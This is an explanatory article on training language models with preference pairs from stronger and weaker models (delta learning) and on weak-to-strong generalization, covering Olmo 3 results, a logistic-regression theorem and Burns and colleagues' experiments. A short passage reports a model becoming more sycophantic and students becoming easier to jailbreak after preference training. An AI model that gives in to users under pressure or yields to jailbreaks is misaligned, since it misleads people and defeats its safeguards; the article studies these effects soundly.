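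A judge can agree with a preference label that is wrong. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked the size rule against known answers for seven pairs of models, on reasoning problems and on tasks where an agent searches for information. Only 18 to 24% of the preference pairs had one correct and one incorrect answer. In most of the others, both answers were wrong. When exactly one answer was correct, it came from the larger model in 84.5 to 89.1% of cases on search but only about 66% on reasoning, so about a third of those reasoning labels favored the incorrect answer.

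Delta learning can work even when many labels are wrong, because their effects partly cancel out over a large dataset. If 66% of labels are right and 34% are wrong, training still pushes the model towards correct answers overall, but about a third as strongly as with perfect labels. For any task with known answers, a developer can measure the share of correct labels before training by checking a few hundred pairs.

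### Olmo 3's preference stage

Olmo 3, released in late 2025, used delta learning as one stage of its post-training pipeline. Its reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The usual approach of judging answers needs a varied pool of models, but few open models showed their reasoning, which gave the developers a practical reason to use just two. Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answers to 200,000 prompts, and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. The developers removed chosen answers with faults such as mentions of other AI companies, but they left the rejected answers unfiltered because errors in them might make the contrast more useful.

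They compared DPO with SFT on a development version of the 7B model:

| Model | Average over ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen answers | 83.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected answers | 35.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 70.3 |
| The same, after more SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 |
| The same, after DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

More SFT lowered the score on every benchmark. DPO gave its largest gains on competition mathematics and code, including a rise from 58.8 to 66.3 on AIME 2025, but it lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 79.7 to 75.2.

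The SFT result is surprising because Qwen3-32B scored 13 points higher than the student, and Geng and colleagues had found that imitating a stronger model helps. Olmo 3's developers suggest that the new answers were worse than those the student had already trained on. The earlier data included reasoning from two other strong models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and the developers had checked many of those answers for correctness. A model's benchmark score is evidently not enough to predict whether imitating it will help. A student that has already learned most of what it can from imitation may still learn something new from preference pairs.

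The developers then tested whether the gain would last through reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. They ran 1,000 steps of it from the SFT checkpoint and from the DPO checkpoint:

| Training stages | Average over ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

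The lead from DPO shrank only from 2.6 to 2.2 points. Reinforcement learning also more than recovered the loss on IFEval, bringing the score to 82.3. These scores come from single evaluation runs, so small differences on individual tests mean little. On AIME, the DPO model was more likely than the SFT model to solve a problem at least once in up to 32 attempts. That could make it a better starting point, because reinforcement learning can only reward correct answers the model sometimes finds.

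### Combining size and a judge

For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a long chain of thought, the developers combined size-labelled pairs with pairs judged by GPT-4.1. They had first tried to update their older judged dataset with a better judge and newer models, but this brought no improvement, apparently because nearly all the new models were good and their answers no longer differed much. They then made sure the pool always included weak models and used the worst answer as the rejected one. Training on both kinds of pair worked better than training on either alone.

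Larger models tend to write longer answers, so the student learned to be wordy. To counter this, the developers limited the difference in length between chosen and rejected answers to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data. They also found that different skills peaked at different amounts of preference data and that training beyond the peak lowered scores, so they tuned the size of the dataset, like the learning rate.

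Geng and Lambert also report that some models in this work introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Another problem was that the weaker of two SFT checkpoints could end up well ahead after DPO, so a team that picks its SFT checkpoint before trying DPO may pick the wrong one.

### Mixed results elsewhere

Geng and Lambert say that the developers of SmolLM3, another open model, arrived at a similar way of building preference data. Researchers in 2026 have mostly tested how far the method extends.

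*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) applied this method to mathematical reasoning, with pairs from a 7B and a 3B reasoning model. DPO on these pairs improved the student about as much as DPO on correct and incorrect answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, as sorted by an automatic checker. SFT on the 7B model's answers made the student worse, while SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers improved it. Geng and colleagues found the same pattern. However, *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* reports that preferring a 7B model over a 3B model from ZeroSearch, a family of models trained to search for information, did not improve a stronger student.

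The most serious challenge comes from Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They took a judged preference dataset made for OLMo 2 1B and kept the prompts, but replaced the chosen answers with Qwen3-4B's and the rejected answers with Qwen3-0.6B's. They trained six models on each version. The figures are percentage-point changes in the average over seven benchmarks.

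| Student | Many models and a judge | Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +3.18 | +0.15 |
| Gemma2-2B-it | +3.83 | +1.64 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +2.64 | −1.02 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | +1.14 | −2.99 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +0.52 | −0.71 |
| Aya-23-8B | +1.77 | +0.76 |

Curci and colleagues also trained students on data from four other pairs, drawn from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families, with little better results. OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model the prompts were chosen for, gained 4.80 points over four benchmarks when trained on the judged data, but lost an average of 0.14 when trained on data from each of the five single pairs.

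Curci and colleagues think the students learned to recognise which model wrote an answer instead of learning what made it better. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. Someone who always guesses that the answer with bullet points is the chosen one, and flips a coin when both or neither have them, will be right this often:

½ + ½ · (0.80 − 0.30) = 75%

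More data from the same two models does not lower this figure. When a judge chooses between answers from many models, the same habit appears in some chosen answers and some rejected ones, so it predicts the label less well.

The data supports the first part of this explanation. In the pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, the chosen answer was longer 82% of the time, compared with 55% in the judged data. The OLMo 2 pairs had no such length bias, but their chosen and rejected answers were formatted differently. For one OLMo 2 model pair, a simple classifier given only features such as bold text and answer markers separated chosen from rejected answers to mathematics problems with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For another model pair, it scored 1. Students trained on single-pair data also became much better at distinguishing chosen from rejected answers than those trained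 on judged data, without a matching gain on the benchmarks.

It is harder to show that these shortcuts caused the poor results. Curci and colleagues did not retrain without the shortcuts. Instead, they sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score and built pairs in which the chosen answer always came from a higher tier than the rejected one. Compared with the average for a single pair of models, this raised the gain from 0.55 to 1.45 points for Qwen2-1.5B, from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma2-2B and from 0.15 to 0.54 for Qwen1.5-4B. Mistral-7B did not benefit. All the gains stayed well below those from the judged data, so either using more models doesn't remove the shortcuts by itself or judging the answers helps in some other way.

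These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who found that single-pair data matched judged data on two students. Training settings may explain part of the conflict. Curci and colleagues found that single-pair data often damaged the student at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and worked best at 10⁻⁷ or lower. In some of their early runs, including those in the table, they tried nothing below 10⁻⁷, whereas Geng and colleagues went down to 5 × 10⁻⁸.

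The answers also differed. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, the chosen answers averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 777, perhaps because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it hit the limit. A student could not have scored well on those pairs just by preferring longer answers. But length can't fully explain the results, because the OLMo 2 pairs had no length bias and still did poorly. Nobody seems to have trained the same student on both groups' pairs with the same settings, which would be the most direct way to find out.

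Before training on the pairs, a developer can check them for shortcuts with a small classifier that uses only length and formatting to guess which answer is the chosen one. The classifier should be run separately on each kind of prompt, because a feature that favours the chosen answer in mathematics and the rejected one in chat can cancel out in the overall figure. If the classifier guesses well, the developer can filter the pairs by length, as Olmo 3's developers did, or add answers from more models.

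## Why pairs of poor answers can improve a better model

Geng and colleagues improved a student model with pairs of answers from weaker models, while Curci and colleagues found that such pairs often had little effect or did harm. A theorem that Geng and colleagues proved for a much simpler kind of model helps explain both results. It gives a condition under which two poor teachers improve a better student, and this condition can fail even when one teacher is stronger than the other.

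### Models as directions

The theorem is about logistic regression with two classes. Each example is a list of d random numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space, and a flat boundary through the centre separates the classes. An arrow at right angles to the boundary describes it completely. The true direction is the arrow for the correct boundary. The student and the two teachers each have their own boundary, with its own arrow.

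A model's strength α is the cosine of the angle between its arrow and the true direction, so a perfect model has a strength of 1 and a model that guesses at random has 0. Suppose a student has α_0 = 0.8 (79.5% accuracy), a stronger teacher has α_c = 0.5 (66.7%) and a weaker teacher has α_r = 0.3 (59.7%), where c and r stand for chosen and rejected.

For each example, training makes the stronger teacher's label more likely and the weaker teacher's label less likely. These effects cancel when the teachers agree, so the student learns only from their disagreements. If the teachers' errors are unrelated, they disagree on about 45% of examples, and the stronger teacher is right in only 58% of those. Over many examples, this small majority is enough to move the student's vector, on average, in the direction of the stronger teacher's vector minus the weaker teacher's, with each teacher's vector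 scaled to length 1.

### When the difference helps

A small move in that direction improves the student if κ is positive:

κ = (α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) − α_0 · overlap

Each arrow has a part along the true direction and a part at right angles to it, which is the model's error. The overlap is the dot product of the student's error with the difference between the teachers' errors, so it is positive when that difference points in broadly the same direction as the student's error.

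The formula comes from asking how far the move turns the student's arrow. The teachers' difference points towards the truth by α_c − α_r. But part of the move lies along the student's own arrow, which makes the arrow longer without turning it. Taking that part away leaves

κ = (α_c − α_r) − α_0 · (s_c − s_r)

where s_c and s_r are the cosines between each teacher's arrow and the student's. The stronger teacher therefore has to be closer to the truth without being too much closer to the student. A teacher can resemble the student because both are right or because both make the same mistakes, and separating the two gives the version with the overlap.

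With the strengths above, the useful term is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072. If the overlap is zero, κ is 0.072 and the student improves, even though both teachers are much worse than it is. If the overlap is 0.12, the second term is 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.096 and κ is −0.024. The guarantee no longer holds, and on average the student gets worse from the first step. The break-even overlap is 0.09.

The overlap must be smaller for a better student to improve. For a student with a strength of 0.95, or about 90% accuracy, the same teachers give a useful term of only 0.0195, and the break-even overlap falls to about 0.02.

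### Why many dimensions help

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. If the teachers' errors point in random directions, the overlap is therefore usually small, while the useful term stays the same. With 100 dimensions, the overlap in this example has a standard deviation of about 0.08, and roughly one pair of teachers in eight would exceed the break-even value. With 10,000 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.008, and almost no pairs would exceed it.

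Geng and colleagues give a similar example with a more cautious bound. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% can improve a student with an accuracy of 80%. Language models have billions of parameters, so random overlaps should matter very little. The assumption that errors are random is the weak point, since real models learn from much of the same text.

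### Why training has to stop in time

The difference between the teachers points only partly towards the truth. Early in training, the useful part turns the student's arrow in the right direction, and the rest does little harm. But the harm grows with the square of the distance the student has moved, so it eventually outweighs the benefit.

Suppose the overlap is zero, the teachers' errors are unrelated and the student's arrow starts with length 1. Accuracy rises from 79.5% to a peak of 79.6% when the arrow has moved by 0.07, then falls back to 79.5% by 0.14. If training never stopped, the student's arrow would end up pointing along the teachers' difference, and accuracy would fall to 55%.

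A gain of 0.1 points is far smaller than the 6.2 points the Tülu student gained from its best pair, so the theorem explains why improvement is possible but not how large it will be. The theorem also uses a simpler loss than DPO's, because the push never weakens. DPO pushes less once the student clearly prefers the chosen answer, though Olmo 3's developers still found that training on too many pairs lowered scores.

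The gain is larger if the teachers share most of their errors, because those errors cancel in the subtraction. If the cosine between their errors is 0.8, the student's accuracy peaks at 80.0% instead of 79.6%. This favors taking both teachers from one model family, but the evidence that models in the same family share more errors is mixed. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, accuracy on individual questions correlated at 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between same-family pairs and other pairs when the models estimated quantities.

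Curci and colleagues extend the theorem's idea of noise beyond wrong answers to habits such as formatting. A consistent difference in style makes the teachers' difference longer without pointing it closer to the truth. Even if the overlap is zero, the best stopping point then comes sooner and the gain is smaller. This could explain their finding that data from a single pair worked best at very low learning rates, but nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

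### When a teacher shares the student's mistakes

Shared mistakes are harmful when the student shares more of them with the stronger teacher than with the weaker one. Mistakes it shares with both largely cancel. The table uses the same strengths as the example and varies the cosine between the student's error and each teacher's error.

| Error shared with stronger teacher | Error shared with weaker teacher | Overlap | κ |
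|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.072 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.03 | 0.097 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.14 | −0.040 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.19 | 0.222 |

Shared training data could easily produce the harmful case. Suppose the student and the stronger teacher have both learned a misconception that is common on the web, while the weaker teacher is too small to have learned it and guesses instead. The chosen answer then repeats the student's mistake, and the rejected answer is sometimes correct. Training on each such pair strengthens the misconception. Fine-tuning the student on the stronger teacher's outputs could have the same effect. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) describes this kind of distillation as a primary source of hidden dependence between models.

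Models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third for random wrong answers. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. The paper's regression predicts that when a student one standard deviation more accurate than average and its teacher are both wrong, they will agree 66% of the time if the teacher is average and 74% if the teacher is as accurate as the student. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure of similarity.

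This suggests that the stronger teacher will often share more of the student's mistakes, though it also makes fewer mistakes in total, which leaves fewer to share. None of these studies measured the overlap itself or showed that shared data causes it. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Training on the same web text is one explanation it offers, but similar fine-tuning and architectures are others. A surprising outcome would also push every forecaster's error in the same direction.

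A developer can check for the problem on questions with known answers. The stronger teacher should be right more often than the weaker one on the questions the student gets wrong. With only two possible answers, this happens exactly when its lead over the weaker one is larger in accuracy than in agreement with the student, which is close to what κ requires.

When the correct answers aren't known, the similarity of the models' text gives a rougher indication of whether they fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how much structure 38 models' responses shared by compressing them together, then tested the models on ten other benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, agreement in failures was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. The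 relationship held after controlling for capability and for similarity of meaning, but it was too weak to determine which particular teacher to choose.

### When the stronger teacher behaves worse

Geng and colleagues define strength as accuracy, but the algebra works for any behaviour that a direction can represent. It follows, though they do not say so in their proof, that κ's useful term changes sign when the more capable teacher is worse at the behaviour. Suppose the true direction represents keeping to a correct answer under pressure, and the strengths are 0.3 for the more capable teacher and 0.5 for the other. The useful term is then −0.072. Having many dimensions no longer helps, because it removes the random overlap that might have offset the harm, so the student will almost certainly get worse.

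Each behaviour would have its own true direction, so training on the same pairs can improve a model's mathematics while weakening its resistance to pressure. Consistent with this, OLMo-3-7B became more sycophantic during a preference stage that raised its scores.

Geng and colleagues' safety tests offer a partial check. The tests measured how well each model resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Before preference training, the student averaged 90.1 across three tests.

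| Preference data | Larger teacher | Smaller teacher | Student afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.6 | 71.1 | 74.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 80.5 | 74.4 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 71.1 | 66.8 | 89.2 |
| Tülu 3's judged data | – | – | 79.1 |

The student lost the most in the one case where the larger teacher was easier to jailbreak, and Geng and colleagues suspect this negative difference was why. But the student also lost 8.1 points with the Llama pair, whose larger model was harder to jailbreak, so the sign of the difference can't be the whole explanation. All four datasets used nearly the same prompts, which Geng and colleagues think may have contributed to the general decline. The student's average score for refusing openly unsafe requests barely changed, so a developer who tested only those requests would have missed the problem.

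### What pairs of reasoning traces differ in

In logistic regression, the two teachers can differ only in which label they give. Two written solutions to a mathematics problem can differ in many ways, and *Decomposing the Delta* tries to find out which of them matter. It distinguishes two kinds of difference:

- The generator-level difference is the gap in capability between the model that wrote the chosen answers and the model that wrote the rejected ones.
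- The sample-level difference is the gap in quality between the two answers in one particular pair.

The researchers had GPT-OSS-120b rate the quality of individual solutions from 1 to 5 on five dimensions. Factuality means using the values and constraints given in the problem. Strategy coherence means that the overall plan is sensible, and step coherence means that each step follows from the previous one. Computational precision covers arithmetic and algebra, and signal-to-noise penalises repetition and digressions.

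The student was Nemotron-8B. The researchers always used s1-3B for the rejected answers and tried increasingly capable models for the chosen ones. The table gives the chosen answers' average lead over the rejected ones on each dimension.

| Chosen model | Step coherence | Factuality | Precision | Strategy coherence | Signal-to-noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1-7B | 0.96 | 1.06 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
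| s1-14B | 1.60 | 1.54 | 1.39 | 1.44 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron-4B | 1.77 | 1.68 | 1.56 | 1.54 | 0.74 |
| Nemotron-8B | 2.01 | 1.70 | 1.71 | 1.74 | 1.18 |
| s1-32B | 2.00 | 1.71 | 1.67 | 1.76 | 1.21 |
| Nemotron-49B | 2.08 | 1.77 | 1.69 | 1.81 | 1.34 |

Making the chosen model more capable steadily improved the student's results in science and code but hardly changed its results in mathematics, even though all the training problems were mathematical. The researchers suggest that the student was already too good at mathematics to gain much more, and they attribute the gains in science and code to the wider differences in reasoning quality.

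The experiment does not establish that attribution. The rejected model stayed the same, so the difference grew only when the chosen answers improved, and either change could explain the gains. The ratings also rose very little between the strongest models. Nemotron-49B scores 77.0 on MMLU-Pro, a test of expert knowledge, against 57.7 for Nemotron-8B, but its lead in step coherence is only 0.07 larger. Varying the rejected model while keeping the chosen one fixed would help separate the two explanations.

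### Does the chosen answer have to be right?

Another experiment tested whether the signal is simply that one answer is correct and the other isn't. It used answers that Nemotron-4B gave to 3,500 problems, paired in all four combinations of correct and incorrect. The student's average in mathematics was 71.1% before training, and every combination raised it, even incorrect answers chosen over correct ones. The best combination, correct answers chosen over incorrect ones, raised it to 73.0%. The worst, incorrect answers chosen over other incorrect ones, raised it to 71.9%.

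Correctness therefore accounts for at most 1.1 points of difference between the combinations. The researchers conclude that much of the signal is in the quality of the reasoning, but the gains may have another explanation. All the answers came from one model. If nothing besides correctness determined which answer was chosen, pairs of two correct answers had no consistent difference in quality for the student to learn. Any gain from such pairs would then be a general effect of the training, or of keeping the best-performing checkpoint from each run, which can easily add a few tenths of a point. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, reversing the labels lowered the student's score.

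On science questions, the correctness of the rejected answers seemed to matter more than that of the chosen ones. The student's scores averaged 57.2% when the rejected answers were incorrect and 56.7% when they were correct. The correctness of the chosen answers changed scores by only about 0.1 points. These gaps are very small, but they fit the researchers' suggestion that learning to avoid bad reasoning transfers better than learning to imitate good solutions.

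### Fewer pairs with larger differences

If the student learns from the judged differences between answers, pairs with larger differences should teach it more. The researchers tested this with answers from s1-32B and s1-3B. They ranked the pairs by the difference on each dimension and trained the student on the top 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000, or on all 16,500. On hard mathematics problems, the student scored 60% after training on the full set and within 0.65 points of that after training on any set of 5,000. Training on 1,000 pairs improved its score on these problems by up to 2.3 points.

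Selecting pairs by step coherence gave the best results most consistently. However, the top 1,000 pairs by step coherence and by strategy coherence overlapped by 87.1%, so the experiment can't really distinguish the two criteria. The paper also doesn't report results for 5,000 pairs picked at random, so it's unclear whether the benefit comes from the selection or whether any 5,000 pairs would work about as well as 16,500. A developer considering paying a judge to filter pairs should test a random selection first.

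### Similar gains from different habits

Two pairs can raise a student's score by similar amounts and teach it very different behaviour. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* trained Qwen3-8B as a search agent on pairs from several model families. One pair came from Search-R1 models, which reinforcement learning had trained to search, and another from ordinary Qwen3 models. Both raised the student's average score over seven tests, from 50.7 to 53.7 and 52.9. The researchers then looked at how the student behaved on 500 questions:

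| Training | Verified information (%) | Adapted its searches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 23.6 |
| Search-R1 pair | 5.3 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3 pair | 75.9 | 14.7 |

The Search-R1 pair almost eliminated checking, which the test scores alone would not have revealed because the student's answers got better on average. Merging the separately trained weight changes from these two pairs gave a student that did both fairly often (61.2% and 56.7%). Merging the changes from four pairs raised the average score to 58.0, while training on all four sets of pairs together reached only 52.8. In the logistic-regression model, mixing the pairs would average their effects, so the theorem doesn't explain why merging worked so much better than training on them together.

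### What a judge cannot show

A judge can rate only the qualities in its instructions. The five dimensions in *Decomposing the Delta* cover logic and brevity, so they would miss a difference in how readily two models give in to a user. That difference also rarely appears in solutions to mathematics problems. The ratings can therefore show that the chosen answers contain better reasoning, but not that better reasoning is all the student learns from them.

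Judges also have trouble spotting mistakes they would make themselves. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers to mark another's. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly ones from the same developer, because it marked shared wrong answers as correct. GPT-OSS-120b rated reasoning instead of comparing final answers, and was instructed not to solve the problems, so the effect may be larger or smaller in its ratings. But if a judge shares a misconception with the stronger teacher, it will probably rate the chosen answer highly in the pairs that strengthen that misconception. Questions with independently checked answers can catch these cases, and so can tests of the trained student for each behaviour that matters.

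## Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Delta learning trains a student on the difference between two teachers. Weak-to-strong generalization uses only one weak teacher and trains a strong student to imitate its labels, including the wrong ones. In most experiments, the student still ends up better than the teacher. The size of the improvement depends on the task, and it was small on the task closest to alignment.

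### The procedure and how to score it

In the experiment that Burns and colleagues designed in 2023, a small model fine-tuned on true labels (the teacher) labels new examples for a large model (the student). A copy of the large model fine-tuned on true labels sets the ceiling, and the performance gap recovered is

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, PGR is 10/20, or 50%. A student that scored 58% would have a PGR of −10%.

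PGR becomes unstable when the teacher is almost as good as the ceiling. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka et al., 2025) reports a test on product reviews where the teacher scored 67.71% and the ceiling was 69.42%. Because the gap was only 1.71 points, each point of student accuracy changed PGR by 58 points. The student from plain fine-tuning scored 68.61%, so a gain of 0.9 points over the teacher gave it a PGR of 53%. A student from another method scored 63.23% and had a PGR of −263%. If such a test had 1,000 questions, the standard error of the student's score would be about 1.5 points, or more than 80 points of PGR. A PGR is therefore hard to interpret without the three scores behind it, and averages over tasks with very different gaps are unreliable.

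Computing PGR also requires true labels, both to train the ceiling model and to test the models. Researchers can therefore measure it only on tasks that people can already label correctly, although the method is meant for tasks that they can't.

### What plain fine-tuning achieved

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The models answered yes-or-no questions made from 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. They also had to name the best move in chess puzzles. For reward modelling, they predicted which of two answers a person had preferred, using the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

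| Task | PGR from plain fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | above 20% even for very large gaps, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest teachers, up to more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | about 10%, almost never above 20% | no clear benefit |

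Students beat their teachers in nearly every combination of model sizes. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2. In chess, however, larger students recovered less of the gap with a given teacher. Bootstrapping, in which each model labels data for the next, slightly larger one, improved the chess results, but it helped only a little on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

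The result for reward modelling matters most for alignment because reward models bring human judgement into reinforcement learning. If people can't judge a system's answers well, the hope is that a strong reward model trained on their judgements will be more accurate than they are, but with a PGR of 10% it would be only slightly so. Its errors would also do more damage than a classifier's, because reinforcement learning would push a language model towards answers that the reward model overrates. Burns and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning from human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

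They measured only the reward models' accuracy and did not train a language model against one. Jeon and colleagues came closer by having Qwen2.5-0.5B choose the more harmless of two answers and training Qwen2.5-7B on its choices with DPO. GPT-4o judged the results, giving win rates of 59.8% for the teacher, 61.5% for the student and 67.0% for a student trained on true preferences. The PGR was therefore 23%, far below the best results on language tasks.

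Part of the problem is that students copy their teachers' errors. In many of Burns and colleagues' experiments, students agreed with their teachers noticeably more often than the teachers were right. Suppose a teacher is right on 70% of examples and its student agrees with it on 80%. They can both be right on at most 70%, so they make the same mistake on at least 10%.

Longer training makes the copying worse. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy in reward modelling often rose and then fell, well before it had seen every example once. Stopping at the best point would have raised PGR by about 5 points in reward modelling and 15 points on language tasks, but finding that point requires true labels. Stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels gained only about 5 of the 15 points. An auxiliary loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own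 predictions reduced the copying. AI agents have since searched for better methods.

### How the experiment differs from people supervising stronger systems

Burns and colleagues have two reservations about the analogy. Future models will know what mistakes people make, and today's models saw human-level work in pretraining. Both suggest that the paper's results look better than they would if people were supervising stronger models. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller students did, but that trend could reverse when the teacher is a person whose mistakes the student can predict.

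Burns and colleagues used images to test whether the method depends on what the student saw in pretraining. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled photographs for DINO, a family of networks that had learned from images without labels. Training one linear layer on top of DINO with AlexNet's labels gave a PGR of 40 to 60%, depending on the DINO model. Jeon and colleagues repeated this with one of the DINO models and got an accuracy of 54.9% for the teacher, 66.8% for the student and 74.5% for the ceiling, which is a PGR of 61%. The method therefore doesn't need a student that has already seen the labels. But people can easily recognise objects in photographs, so the test gives little evidence about skills that no person has.

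Human errors may also be of a different kind from a small network's. A shared human bias that follows a simple rule would be much easier for a strong model to learn than a weak model's scattered mistakes. In Burns and colleagues' early experiments with artificial teachers, students outperformed their teacher by more when its errors were hard to imitate.

### Why a student can beat its teacher

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain the effect with a simple teacher whose mistakes are easy to follow. It labels a film review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise gives no label.

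A student that only counts words can match this teacher perfectly by learning the same two words, but then it does no better than the teacher. The teacher's mistakes are harder to copy for a student that represents the meaning of a review. Suppose a negative review contains the phrase "an incredible waste of time", and the teacher labels it positive because of the word "incredible". Many reviews with nearly the same meaning contain "horrible" instead, and the teacher labels those correctly. A student that treats similar reviews alike can't copy the mistake without also getting those reviews wrong, which would make its overall fit to the labels worse. It therefore fits the labels best by correcting some of them, which Lang and colleagues call pseudolabel correction.

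Their theorem makes the argument precise. Two examples are neighbours if, say, one is a paraphrase of the other. Take any sufficiently large group of correctly labelled examples that the student might get right. Find the share of wrongly labelled examples that have a neighbour in the group, and divide it by the group's share of all correctly labelled examples. The expansion c is the lowest value this ratio takes. For a student that always gives neighbours the same label, and a teacher with error rate α,

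student's true error ≤ student's disagreement with the weak labels + α · (1 − 1.5c)

Without expansion, the bound is the student's disagreement with the teacher plus the teacher's error. When c is above two thirds, the second term is negative, and the student can provably match the true labels more closely than the labels it was trained on.

Lang and colleagues tested this on real film reviews, using a linear classifier on top of a pretrained sentence model. The student's figures are from the worst of five runs.

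| Reviews | Expansion | Teacher's error (%) | Student's disagreement with teacher (%) | Student's true error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11 | 12 | 4 |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33 | 29 | 35 |

For negative reviews, the formula gives a bound of 9%, below the teacher's 11%, and a tighter version gives 5%. For positive reviews, the bound is 37%, which does not guarantee any correction, and none occurred. The theory thus predicted where the student would improve, but this is only one small task, and the expansion estimate came from a rough search for the worst group.

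The student also learned to classify reviews that contain neither word, which the teacher never labelled. It got 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. Lang and colleagues call this coverage expansion. The reason is similar. The unlabelled reviews have neighbours that the teacher labelled, mostly correctly.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) traces expansion to overlap examples, which contain both a simple pattern that the weak model can use and a harder one that only the strong model can use. The weak model labels these examples correctly using the simple pattern, and the strong model learns from the labels what the harder pattern means. The strong model can then handle examples that contain only the harder pattern. A developer who can choose which examples to label would want many overlap examples.

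### What disagreement guarantees

Another line of theory connects the student's improvement to how much it disagrees with its teacher. Suppose the models predict numbers. Let t be the true value, s the student's prediction and w the teacher's. Since t − w equals (t − s) + (s − w), squaring and averaging gives

teacher's error = student's error + disagreement + 2 · average of (t − s)(s − w)

where the errors are mean squared errors and the disagreement is the average of (s − w)². If the last term isn't negative, the student beats the teacher by at least the disagreement. With a teacher's error of 0.10 and a disagreement of 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06.

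That term can't be negative if the student fits the teacher as closely as it can, the student can represent the true function, and it can represent any blend of two functions that it can represent individually. If the term were negative, blending a little of the true function into the student would bring it closer to the teacher, so the student would not have been the closest fit. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends the guarantee to losses that compare probability distributions.

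These are demanding conditions. A linear layer on a frozen network allows blending, but a fully fine-tuned network generally doesn't, and nobody can check that the truth lies within reach. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, prove a bound that needs none of the conditions:

student's error ≤ (√teacher's error + √disagreement)²

In the same example, this allows an error of up to 0.27, almost three times the teacher's. When a student disagrees with its teacher, it may have corrected a mistake or made one of its own, and a developer can't tell which from the amount of disagreement.

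For classification, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* derives limits on the student from the teacher's accuracy and calibration, meaning how well the teacher's confidence matches how often it is right. The paper also advises against training the student for too long, which is consistent with the overfitting that Burns and colleagues saw.

### What pretraining contributes

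All these explanations assume that the student already represents the task well. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much pretraining that takes. The students were 154 checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from that of OLMo-7B, and the teachers were 1B models. Each student learned from weak labels which of two answers was more harmless or more helpful.

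Early checkpoints did not beat their teachers. For Pythia, the student's advantage over its teacher was essentially absent in the first 15 checkpoints, then grew with pretraining and eventually levelled off, with scores fluctuating from one checkpoint to the next. Pretraining beyond that point did not stop the student from reproducing the errors in its labels.

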